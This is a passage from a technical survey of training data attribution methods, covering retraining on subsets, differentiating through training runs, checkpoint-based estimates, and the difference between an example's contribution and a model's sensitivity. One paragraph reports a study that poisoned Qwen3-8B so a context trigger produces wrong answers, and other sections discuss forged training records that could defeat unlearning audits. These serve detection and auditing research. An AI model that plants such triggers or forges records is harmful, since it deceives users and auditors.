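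Any one of these problems would prevent the kind of attribution described so far, which requires fixed parameters, a measured output that comes from the model alone, and the gradient of that output. Having the weights solves all three. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are sufficient for testing and comparing models, but only sometimes for explaining why a model behaves as it does. Questions about the role of training data often require "some combination of training data, checkpoints, and gradients", and several training runs with different seeds make the conclusions stronger.

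The paper's summary table is a little generous about testing. It gives open weights an unqualified "yes" for model evaluation, but the paper later warns that a model may have seen the test questions during training, which can seriously distort the results if nobody knows about it. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve new problems, and not just answer the test questions correctly, may therefore need the training data too.

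Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose a closed model because it is reported to be the most capable, since the comparisons behind such reports are unreliable. To address the concern that open models are hard to run, they point to free services that let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models. The European Open Source AI Index similarly describes only a limited role for research through APIs.

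The reply about capability works better for comparisons than for attribution. A study of OLMo's training data explains OLMo, but its findings may not carry over to a larger model with different data. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are the right subject for some research, including work on the harms of widely used products, where a single example can matter. An outsider can record that a closed model gave dangerous advice, but only the developer can give the access needed to trace that advice to particular training documents.

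## What the training algorithm and checkpoints make possible

A developer who wants to trace dangerous advice to training documents can retrain the model without the documents they suspect. They can also work back through the updates of the original run, which usually takes less computation but needs better records. Some methods need a run that the developer can repeat exactly, while others need only a few checkpoints.

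### Training again without some of the data

A developer can train on many random subsets of the data and score each example by comparing the runs that included it with the runs that didn't. Every run then counts towards every example's score, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs a separate run for each example. Researchers usually fit a linear regression that uses the list of examples in each subset to predict the measured output, and take the coefficients as scores. They call this regression a datamodel, and the linear datamodeling score is named after it.

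Sharing runs has limited benefit because one example's effect is tiny compared with the differences between runs. Suppose that leaving out an email raises the loss by 0.001, and that losses vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $m$ runs, half of which include the email, the estimated effect has a standard error of $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{m}$. Reducing that to half the true effect, or 0.0005, takes 160,000 runs. Even checking other methods' scores can take many runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used 100 subsets with up to 100 seeds each, for a total of up to 10,000 runs.

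Removing a whole group of examples takes much less compute. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, calculations in words, and calculations in code. The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never the reverse order, which Lee and colleagues kept for a 200-problem test.

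One experiment started from a checkpoint of a 152-million-parameter model that solved 17 of 200 test problems, then continued training with one group of data removed. With a random eighth of the data removed, the model went on to solve 148 problems on average. Without the single facts it solved 126, and without the worked examples it solved none. The worked examples were the only format that matched the test, so they may have helped partly by teaching the model how to lay out an answer.

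Nobody can run such experiments on a model without its training algorithm.

### Differentiating through a whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, scores every training example for one measured output without retraining. It gives each example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let $f(w)$ be the measured output after training with weights $w$. For small changes to the weights,

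$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1),$$

where the derivatives are taken at $w = \mathbf{1}$, the original run. Setting $w_i$ to 0 changes the prediction by $-\partial f/\partial w_i$, which is therefore the attribution score $a_i$.

The difficulty is that $f$ includes the whole of training. Write $s_t$ for the state of the run at step $t$, meaning the parameters and, for Adam, its running averages. Each update has the form

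$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, G_t), \qquad G_t = \sum_{z_i \in B_t} w_i \nabla_\theta L(z_i; \theta^{(t)}),$$

where $h_t$ is the optimizer's rule. MAGIC starts from the end of the run and works backwards. Let $\Delta_t$ be the derivative of the measured output with respect to the state at step $t$. At the last step, $T$, this is just the gradient of the output at the final parameters. For earlier steps, the chain rule gives

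$$\Delta_t = \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}\Big)^{\!\top} \Delta_{t+1}.$$

The first equation carries the derivative back one step. The second adds up what example $i$ did at each step that used it.

For example, in a one-parameter model trained by plain gradient descent, $\partial s_{t+1}/\partial s_t$ is $1 - \eta H$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H$ the curvature. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $H = 0.5$, each later step shrinks the effect of an earlier change to the parameter by 5%, so about 8% of the effect is left after 50 steps. With $H = -0.5$, each step enlarges the effect by 5%, so after 50 steps it is more than eleven times its original size. A neural network's loss has positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others.

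Working backwards requires the states in reverse order, and storing them all is rarely possible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, estimate that the most direct approach would need terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others. For example, in a run of 1,024 steps, the computer could save every 32nd state. It would then return to the last saved state, replay the 32 steps from there while keeping each state, work back through them, and move to the segment before. It would never hold more than about 64 states and would repeat the run only once. For longer runs, REPLAY divides the segments again, so storage grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. *GUILD* (2026) uses this calculation in imitation learning, where a program learns from recorded demonstrations,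 to score each demonstration by its effect on performance.

All of this works only if replaying a step reproduces the original state. The analyst needs at least one complete training state, which can be the initial one, along with the code, the data order and every other random choice. Parameter checkpoints alone are not enough to replay training with Adam, because the replay also needs Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares.

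Even a developer with all of these may not be able to use the method. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often give infinite derivatives. One cause is that Adam divides by the square root of its average squared gradient, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. Adding a small constant under the root fixes this, but the constant is part of the update rule, so the developer has to choose it before training. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a model with 86 million parameters, a constant of zero gave infinite scores, $10^{-6}$ gave accurate scores for short stretches of training, and $10^{-4}$ stopped the model from learning arithmetic.

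### One specific model or the average

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing MAGIC's predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, while the best earlier method they tried reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change, while the earlier methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

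These figures are for what Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. They fixed every random choice in training, which reduced the variance (what they call the irreducible part of the error) to zero and made a perfect score possible. The test favours MAGIC in one respect, because the earlier methods are designed to predict what the algorithm would produce on average but were tested here on one particular run.

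Predictions become less accurate as more data is removed, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full dataset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and found a correlation of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases.

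The main practical problem with MAGIC is that each measured output needs its own pass through training. In Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 experiment, one test image took about 15 minutes on one data-centre GPU, so a thousand images would take about 250 hours. The two earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long for one image, but they can score further images with almost no extra computation.

Sketched metadifferentiation reduces the number of passes by mixing outputs. Derivatives add up, so one pass on the summed loss of two test images gives the sum of their two lists of scores. With 50 passes for 500 images, the analyst can measure 50 well-chosen mixtures and approximate each image's list as closely as those mixtures allow. Each mixture also requires a forward pass of derivatives through training. On CIFAR-10, the better of the paper's two procedures for predicting retraining reached a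 correlation of 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100, compared with 0.91 with all 500. The other procedure reproduces the scores more closely, with an error of 16% after 100 passes, but its correlation was 0.34 because it concentrates on images with large scores, while the correlation counts every image equally.

### Long runs

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on a small image classifier and two fine-tuning runs. Pretraining a language model takes many more steps, and the exact calculation can break down over such a long run. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to the full training run of their 86-million-parameter model, which took 30,518 steps. As the calculation moved backward through the run, $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.45% over that many steps multiplies a number by about $10^{59}$, and the standard 32-bit format can only represent numbers up to about $3 \times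 10^{38}$. Nearly half of the scores (44.7%) came out infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then capped the size of $\Delta_t$, which made all the scores finite but not accurate. The linear datamodeling score was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from only 12 subsets, which is too few to distinguish such a correlation from zero but enough to rule out a score near the 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

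Short stretches of training gave far better results. Lee and colleagues trained the 152-million-parameter model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints, using blocks of text that the model had not yet seen, and scored only those blocks. To check the scores, they retrained from each checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks. The median correlation was 0.99 at three of the checkpoints and 0.86 at the fourth, where the model had just begun to solve the test problems.

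With the smaller model, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for stretches of 100 steps, then fell to 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Results were also poor with small batches, although the experiments did not fully separate the effects of batch size and number of steps.

A score from such a stretch describes a block's effect on the loss at most 100 steps later. The four stretches began within the first 5,000 steps of a run of more than 91,000, so most of that effect may have disappeared by the end. They were also new branches, with batches eight times as large as the original run's. The experiment therefore shows that the method works over short stretches of training, but it doesn't trace anything in the finished model.

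The rankings of individual blocks were also specific to a single run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks again with a different batch size, optimizer or Adam constant, the correlation between the two rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. Different seeds gave similar figures. This isn't a problem for someone explaining one model, since single-model scores are supposed to describe one run, but a developer choosing data for the next run can't rely on them. Averaging scores over many runs would help, but if the correlation between runs were 0.05, the average of 19 runs would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of another 19.

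The patterns for whole formats were more stable. In most runs, worked examples and single facts had about twice their expected share of both the 5% most helpful blocks and the 5% most harmful. Their average score was close to zero, so a developer could not have known from the scores alone to keep the worked examples. The removal experiment showed that the model learned nothing without them.

### Adding up gradient products

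TracIn avoids the long backward calculation by ignoring how later training alters the effect of each update. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts with an idealized version, in which the score of training example $z_i$ is the total fall in the loss on test example $z$ during the steps that use $z_i$. If each step uses one example, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on $z$ over the run.

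The ideal version requires the test example before training begins. To get around this, Garima and colleagues estimate each fall from gradients. A step on $z_i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t)})$, so the test loss falls by approximately

$$\eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta^{(t)})^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t)}).$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a step that helps one example then also helps the other. In the spam filter, one training email and one test email are both spam and contain only the word "prize". Their product falls from 0.25 at the start of training to about a hundredth of that at the end, because both gradients shrink tenfold. Nearly all of the training email's effect on the test email therefore came early in training.

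The estimate is good for single steps. In a small network for handwritten digits, it had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. But it still needs the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta^{(t_j)})^\top \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t_j)}).$$

The sum over checkpoints assumes that the learning rate is constant between checkpoints and that training uses every example exactly once in each interval. The second assumption suits image classifiers, which typically go through their data many times, but not a model like OPEN-1B, which trained on each document at most once. For any given document, most terms in the sum would come from intervals in which the model didn't train on it, and the analyst would need the data order to find the right term.

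TracIn requires the least of all the methods here. It needs no optimizer state or reruns, and Garima and colleagues got similar results when they ignored the learning rates and weighted all checkpoints equally. But it does need the intermediate checkpoints. With only the last one, the sum has a single term, the product of two gradients at the final parameters.

Garima and colleagues compared scores from various sets of checkpoints with scores from every step of the digit network's training. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full scores better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Adding checkpoints improved the match, especially if they came from periods when the loss was falling fast. In a larger classifier, scores from an early checkpoint highlighted mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from a later one highlighted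 mislabelled trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

However, all of these comparisons use the full version of TracIn as the standard, not retraining. Garima and colleagues' other main evidence is that TracIn found more than 80% of deliberately mislabelled images in the first fifth of its ranking, while two rival methods found less than half. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test can't show whether the method correctly links one example to another. It ranks each image by its influence on its own loss, and the product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) ran a similar test and got exactly the same result from gradient length as from attribution.

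### Dividing the run into segments

SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, accounts for how later training affects an earlier change, but only on average. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* explains that, within each segment of the run, SOURCE treats gradients and curvature as if they varied randomly around fixed averages, independently of each other.

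That assumption turns a long product of matrices into a short formula. Take one direction in parameter space with curvature $\lambda$, and suppose an example pushes with the same average strength at each of $K$ steps. Each push shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every later step, so the total effect is proportional to

$$\eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (1-\eta\lambda)^k = \frac{1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^K}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \lambda}}{\lambda}.$$

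An influence function uses $1/\lambda$ instead, as if training had gone on forever. For 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, both methods give about 1 in a direction with curvature 1. In a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5, because training ended before the parameters could move further. Adding the damping term of 0.1 that follows from the same run lowers the influence function's value to 9.1, close to SOURCE's.

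SOURCE carries the effect forward through each later segment, multiplying it by $e^{-\eta K\lambda}$. In the flat direction, about 90% of the effect remains after another segment of the same length, while almost none remains in the direction with curvature 1. The method can therefore distinguish documents seen early in training from those seen late. The paper reports that SOURCE predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods, particularly for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages.

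Without intermediate checkpoints, the analyst can't measure how the gradients and curvature changed during training. The analyst then has to treat the whole run as a single segment, and SOURCE gives roughly a damped influence function. Calculating the exponent in SOURCE's formula also requires the learning rates and the number of steps.

Six checkpoints are easy to store, but the curvature calculations can still take a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues planned to compare SOURCE with MAGIC but gave up when SOURCE had not finished preparing the first segment after 24 hours. Their only baseline was the product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Its correlations with the results of removing data were between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same short stretches.

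### Recording gradients during training

A developer who plans ahead can save information about each example's gradient during training, which computes these gradients anyway and normally discards them. Full gradients are too large to keep, but in each layer they are sums of products of two vectors, the layer's input and the derivative of the loss with respect to its output. Nautival's tool, Traceprop, multiplies each vector by a small random matrix and stores only the compressed result. On average, dot products between compressed gradients equal those between the originals. The tool also collects statistics for estimating curvature in the same pass.

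This added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time of a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% to that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Both runs trained only small added matrices, so the figures are weak evidence of the added time in full pretraining. On a small transformer, the scores matched those of the best existing tool, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.64.

It is less clear whether gradients from throughout training are better than gradients from the final model. Nautival calculated scores both ways for one fine-tuning run of GPT-2. With TRAK's estimator, the scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the results of retraining when they used gradients from throughout training, and 0.10 when they used final gradients. With plain products, the figures were 0.09 and 0.03. These differences are about the size of the measurement error. In a similar experiment with a slightly larger model, every method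 scored close to zero, possibly because a pretrained model hardly depends on any one fine-tuning example for a task it can already partly do.

Traceprop stores gradients, so an analyst can ask about a new output after training. In-Run Data Shapley, by Wang and others, stores scores instead. It uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule that credits each member of a group with their average contribution across all orders of joining. At each training step, the method calculates each example's credit for reducing the loss on a fixed set of test data and adds it to a running total. As Nautival points out, the method needs the test data before training starts. Answering a later question would mean replaying the run from saved checkpoints, which would use up much of the time saved.

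Both methods work only if gradients were recorded during training. An outsider could use a gradient record that a developer had published, but can't create one from the final model.

### What an incomplete record costs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where such methods go wrong. Their standard is the change in the final loss if one example had been missing from a single update, at step $t$. For plain gradient descent, and leaving out the division by batch size, a first-order estimate of this change is

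$$a_i \approx \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta^f)^\top \Bigg[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \big(I - \eta_k H_k\big)\Bigg] \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. Besides what the analyst needs for the update at step $t$ itself, the product requires the batch, learning rate and parameters at every later step. With a complete training log, an analyst can get all of these right by replaying it.

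But the formula is wrong for most modern models because they are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters, then compared both formulas' predictions with the actual results of leaving examples out. The table gives the rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
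|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

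For the two language models, ignoring the optimizer state cut the correlation roughly in half. The reverse mistake was at least as bad. On a fully connected network trained with plain gradient descent, the AdamW formula scored 0.05, compared with 0.71 for the correct formula. An analyst therefore needs to know which optimizer the developer used.

Deng and colleagues had complete records and varied only the formula, so these figures are an indirect measure of how much accuracy is lost without optimizer states. Someone with the gradient of every batch could recalculate the averages, but someone with only a checkpoint every thousand steps could not, and would also lack most of the Hessians in the product. The study did not test how accuracy falls as checkpoints become sparser, and the closest evidence is still Garima and colleagues' digit network.

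Complete records don't remove all of the error either. The formula assumes that the effect of a missing example is linear at every step, and the resulting errors build up with larger learning rates and longer runs. Deng and colleagues doubled the training data for GPT-2, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96. The AdamW formula's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001.

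They found the same trade-off when they used the scores to choose training data during a run, by estimating how much each candidate would help a certain number of steps later. For the fully connected network, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001, and 25 steps, the longest they tried, at 0.0001.

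## Contribution and sensitivity are different questions

Deng and colleagues could estimate the effect of a single example because they had a complete log of every run. An analyst with only the final model has no such log, and Wei and colleagues see no way for this analyst to "go back in time". So instead of asking about contribution, which is how much an example changed the model through the training that actually took place, they ask about sensitivity. This is how much the finished model would change if training continued with or without the example.

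The case for changing the question is short:

1. An example's contribution depends on the training history, which includes the starting parameters, the order of the data and the size of each update.
2. Different histories can lead to the same final parameters, with different contributions along the way.
3. The final parameters and the training data therefore do not determine what an example contributed.
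4. The analyst can still train the finished model further, with and without the example, and compare the results. This measures sensitivity.

### Two histories, one final model

Take a model with a single parameter, $t$, which is also its prediction for every input. It trains on two examples, $a$ with the correct value $y=4$ and $b$ with $y=2$. Each step uses one example and moves $t$ halfway towards that example's value:

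$$t \leftarrow \frac{t+y}{2}.$$

This is gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(t-y)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.5.

The first run starts at $t = 0$ and trains on $a$, then $b$. The step on $a$ moves $t$ to 2, and the step on $b$ leaves it there. The second run starts at $t = -2$ and trains on $b$, then $a$, so $t$ moves to 0 and then to 2. Both runs used the same data and ended with the same model.

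The contributions differ, though. Without $a$, the first run would have ended at 1, so $a$ contributed 1. Without $b$ it would still have ended at 2, so $b$ contributed nothing. The second run would have ended at 0 without $a$ and at 1 without $b$, so $a$ contributed 2 and $b$ contributed 1. (These figures are $t$ with the example minus $t$ without it.)

Leave-one-out is only one way to define contribution. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) describes methods that instead assign credit over the course of training. The simplest version sums over the training steps that used each example. The table compares leave-one-out, this sum and the Shapley value with two measures that need only the final model.

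| Measure | First run: $a$ | First run: $b$ | Second run: $a$ | Second run: $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the example's own steps | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity to one further step | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Influence function at $t=2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the sensitivity row, the analyst takes one more step of size 0.1 on the summed loss of both examples. At $t=2$ the slope of $a$'s loss is −2 and the slope of $b$'s is 0, so the step moves $t$ to 2.2. Without $a$, $t$ would stay at 2, and without $b$ it would still move to 2.2. The influence function divides the same slopes by 2, the curvature of the summed loss.

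Each of the three definitions of contribution gives different answers for the two runs. The last two rows must be the same for both runs because they depend only on $t=2$ and the data. The influence function happens to match leave-one-out exactly in the first run, but it is off by 1 for both examples in the second, so a test on the first run alone would wrongly suggest that it measures contribution perfectly.

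If the analyst also knew that training started at 0, they could rule out using $b$ and then $a$, because that order would end at 2.5.

### Whether real networks are like this

There is good evidence for the first premise. Language models often train on each document only once, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much the timing matters in a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection. Batches had a large effect on the final model's loss during a very brief opening phase, little effect for a long stretch after that, and a growing effect towards the end. These estimates come from an approximate formula, but a second experiment supports them. Choosing better batches in less than the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing them throughout.

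An example's contribution also depends on the training data that comes after it. Wang and colleagues give the case of an early document about quantum computing. Its lasting effect is small if many similar documents follow, because the model would have learned the same things without it, and larger if few do.

The second premise is easy to establish in principle. We can construct the second run above by starting from $t=2$ and undoing the steps. The same method works for a large model trained by plain gradient descent, as long as the loss has limited curvature and the learning rate is small enough that every update can be undone. Every order of the data then leads to the published parameters from *some* starting point. But real training does not always meet these conditions, and many of those starting points would be very different from the small random numbers that developers use.

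The case of exact duplicates needs no such conditions. Suppose two websites carry the same article word for word, and a model trains on one copy early and the other late. If the developer had swapped the copies, every update and the final model would have been the same, but the two websites would have swapped contributions. As Wang and colleagues point out, an influence function gives both copies the same score.

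Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that entirely different datasets can produce the same model. A training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. In their experiments, they replaced batches in a training record with others that gave almost the same updates.

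In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from such replacements with the small rounding differences that appear when someone repeats a training step on other hardware. The replacement errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. They also conjecture that finding a valid batch with exactly the same gradient may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression. But their test was stricter than the second premise, which requires only that two histories share an endpoint, not that they match at every step. Their results suggest that different datasets rarely produce exact matches in practice, but don't give an analyst a way to recover the true history.

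### Traces of the training order

The final parameters do contain some of the information needed to reconstruct the training history. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test meant to prove that one language model derives from another. Models tend to give higher probability to text from late in training, so the test checks whether the probabilities a model gives to training documents rise with their place in the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the correlation was so strong that it would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million tries.

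The person running this test already knows the training order. Inferring the order from the model is much harder because the probabilities of individual documents are noisy and the trend appears only across many documents.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a clearer trace in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, with made-up names replacing the names of famous people. A simple classifier could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63% (guessing would give 50%).

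The classifier learned from names whose place in the training order was known. An analyst who doesn't know the order might still recover it by fine-tuning the model on two new datasets, finding the direction that separates them, and using it to sort the older training data. This might work because the direction that separated the last two sets also put the earlier sets in the right order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the method might work for pretraining data but did not try it. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of 5 also made that set look more recent, so the signal reflects the amount of training as well as its timing.

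Even a correct order is only part of the history. In the one-parameter model, an analyst with the order and the update rule could work backwards from 2 to the starting point, but any error in $t$ would double with each step back, so this would soon fail for a long training run. The traces therefore weaken the third step of the argument a little, because some histories can be more likely than others given the final model. Nobody has yet used this to measure what an individual document contributed.

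### Where the two questions coincide

When a model with a strictly convex loss is trained to its minimum, as the spam filter was, the training history makes no difference. The one-parameter model also has a strictly convex loss, but its history matters because each run stopped after two steps, before reaching the minimum of the summed loss at $t=3$.

Suppose the developer had instead trained on both examples together until $t$ reached 3. Without $a$ the minimum would be at 2, and without $b$ it would be at 4. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ would therefore be 1 and −1, wherever training started. An analyst who continued training from 3, leaving out one example, would also end at 2 or 4 and get the same contributions.

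This works only if the further training also goes all the way to the new minimum. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a regularised logistic regression on pictures of clothing until it reached its optimum. They ranked training examples by the effect of one further gradient step, and again by the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in an example's weight, which, unlike the single step, takes curvature into account. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, even though the model was convex and fully trained.

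Large language models meet neither condition for the two questions to coincide.

### Knowing the recipe but not the seeds

Now suppose the developer of the one-parameter model publishes the training recipe. One coin toss decides whether $t$ starts at 0 or −2, and another decides which example comes first. The analyst can rerun it as often as they like but doesn't know how the coins landed in the original run.

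Averaged over the four possible runs, the leave-one-out contribution is 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. These averages describe the training algorithm and are wrong for both runs that end at $t=2$. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same distinction between questions about an algorithm and questions about one model.

The published parameter rules out the other two runs, which end at 1.5 and 2.5. The contributions of $a$ and $b$ were therefore either 1 and 0 or 2 and 1, and in both cases $a$ contributed exactly 1 more than $b$. So an analyst with a final model can sometimes learn something about contribution. With a good enough recipe, they may be able to narrow the range or compare two examples. For a large network, though, nobody can list all the possible runs and keep the ones that match the published parameters.

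Even the seeds and a complete log may not be enough if the model helps to create its own training data, as it does in reinforcement learning, where a model acts, receives a reward and learns from it. Suppose a chatbot gets a high reward for a joke and then tells more jokes, which also become training data. If the developer deletes the first reward and replays the rest of the log, the replay still includes the later jokes, although the chatbot might never have told them without that reward.

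*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying logs cannot in general recover the full effect of such an event, and gives an example in which the replayed effect and the full effect have opposite signs. The full effect can be recovered in a restricted case, where the model influences later data only through its choice of actions, the analyst knows the probability of each choice, and the log covers the actions that the altered model would take. For models with a reinforcement learning stage, then, even the developer may be unable to determine contribution.

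### Examples the model has already learned

The hardest case for sensitivity is an example that the model already fits. In the second run, $b$ raised $t$ from −2 to 0 and had a leave-one-out contribution of 1. By the end, the model predicted $b$ perfectly, so its gradient was zero and one further step showed no sensitivity to it. Wei and colleagues credit a reviewer with raising this problem, which they call saturation.

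Taking more steps of further training doesn't solve this. After two steps of size 0.1, the sensitivity to $b$ is −0.02, and it reaches −1 if training continues to the minimum. The example now has an effect, but with the opposite sign to its contribution. It raised $t$ during the original training, but it holds $t$ down during further training because $a$ is pulling $t$ above 2.

An experiment by Li and colleagues may show the same problem in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, including poisoned examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The attack worked on 80.9% of the relevant prompts. They ranked the training examples by their estimated effect on the wrong answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. On a scale where a random order gets about 0.1 and a perfect ranking gets 1, gradient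 similarity computed on a single model scored 0.22, while TracIn, which follows the training trajectory, scored 0.87.

Saturation would explain this gap, since a model that has learned the poisoned examples has small gradients on them, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. Using the training trajectory also did not always help. When they looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10 by measuring the loss on trusted images, gradient similarity scored 0.40 and TracIn scored 0.35.

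Leave-one-out retraining can miss learned examples too, even when the training data contains no duplicates. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers a test example that is an exact copy of a training example. Removing the training copy may barely change the model's prediction on the test example if neighbouring training examples keep the decision boundary in place. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that an example played no part, whether the analyst asked about contribution or sensitivity.

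### Which question each user needs answered

A copyright claimant, such as a novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on their book, is asking about contribution because the question concerns past training. Sensitivity is a poor substitute, and its errors favour the company. Suppose the model has memorised the book and gives each correct next word a probability of 0.99. The slope of the loss with respect to that word's logit is then only −0.01, compared with nearly −1 when the word's probability was close to zero. The more thoroughly the model has memorised the book, the less sensitive it is likely to be to a little more training on it.

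The novelist may not need an attribution score if the dispute is about whether the company copied the book. A score is more relevant when a developer wants to divide a payment among contributors, one of the uses Wang and colleagues have in mind. The shares should then add up to the whole. In the one-parameter model, the own-step sums and the Shapley values add up to the total change in $t$, which is 2 in the first run and 4 in the second. The leave-one-out contributions add up to only 1 and 3.

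**Auditors.** Some audits are about the training process. For example, a regulator may want to check that a developer has removed someone's data from a model (machine unlearning). Suppose the owner of $b$ asks the developer of the first run to delete $b$. Retraining from 0 on $a$ alone gives $t=2$, the same model the developer already had, so the regulator can't tell from the parameter whether the developer retrained or did nothing.

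Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check unlearning only by examining the procedure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise finds that definitions based on retraining cannot be audited from the released model alone, and warns that checkpoints and similar evidence may be unavailable or easy to fake. Suliman and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting fakes, because current replacement batches leave errors large enough for an auditor with the full training record to find by recomputing its steps. Developers could also keep better records from the start. Nautival's tool, for instance, stores the source file with every compressed gradient.

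Other audits are about the published model and what people might do with it next. An auditor may want to know which documents would strengthen a dangerous behaviour if someone continued training on them. This is a question about sensitivity, and the auditor can investigate it without knowing the model's training history.

Developers removing bad data need different information depending on how they plan to fix the model. If they will retrain from scratch with new seeds, they need to know how the data affects the models the algorithm produces on average, and the contributions in the old run are only a guide. If they will repair the existing model with further training, they need to know the model's sensitivity to the data.

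Sensitivity can be enough to find bad data. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the training examples they scored, then measured the model's sensitivity to each example over a single pass of further training. Flipped examples ranked above correct ones 99.5% of the time for film review sentences, 76% for credit data and 63% for census data, compared with 50% by chance.

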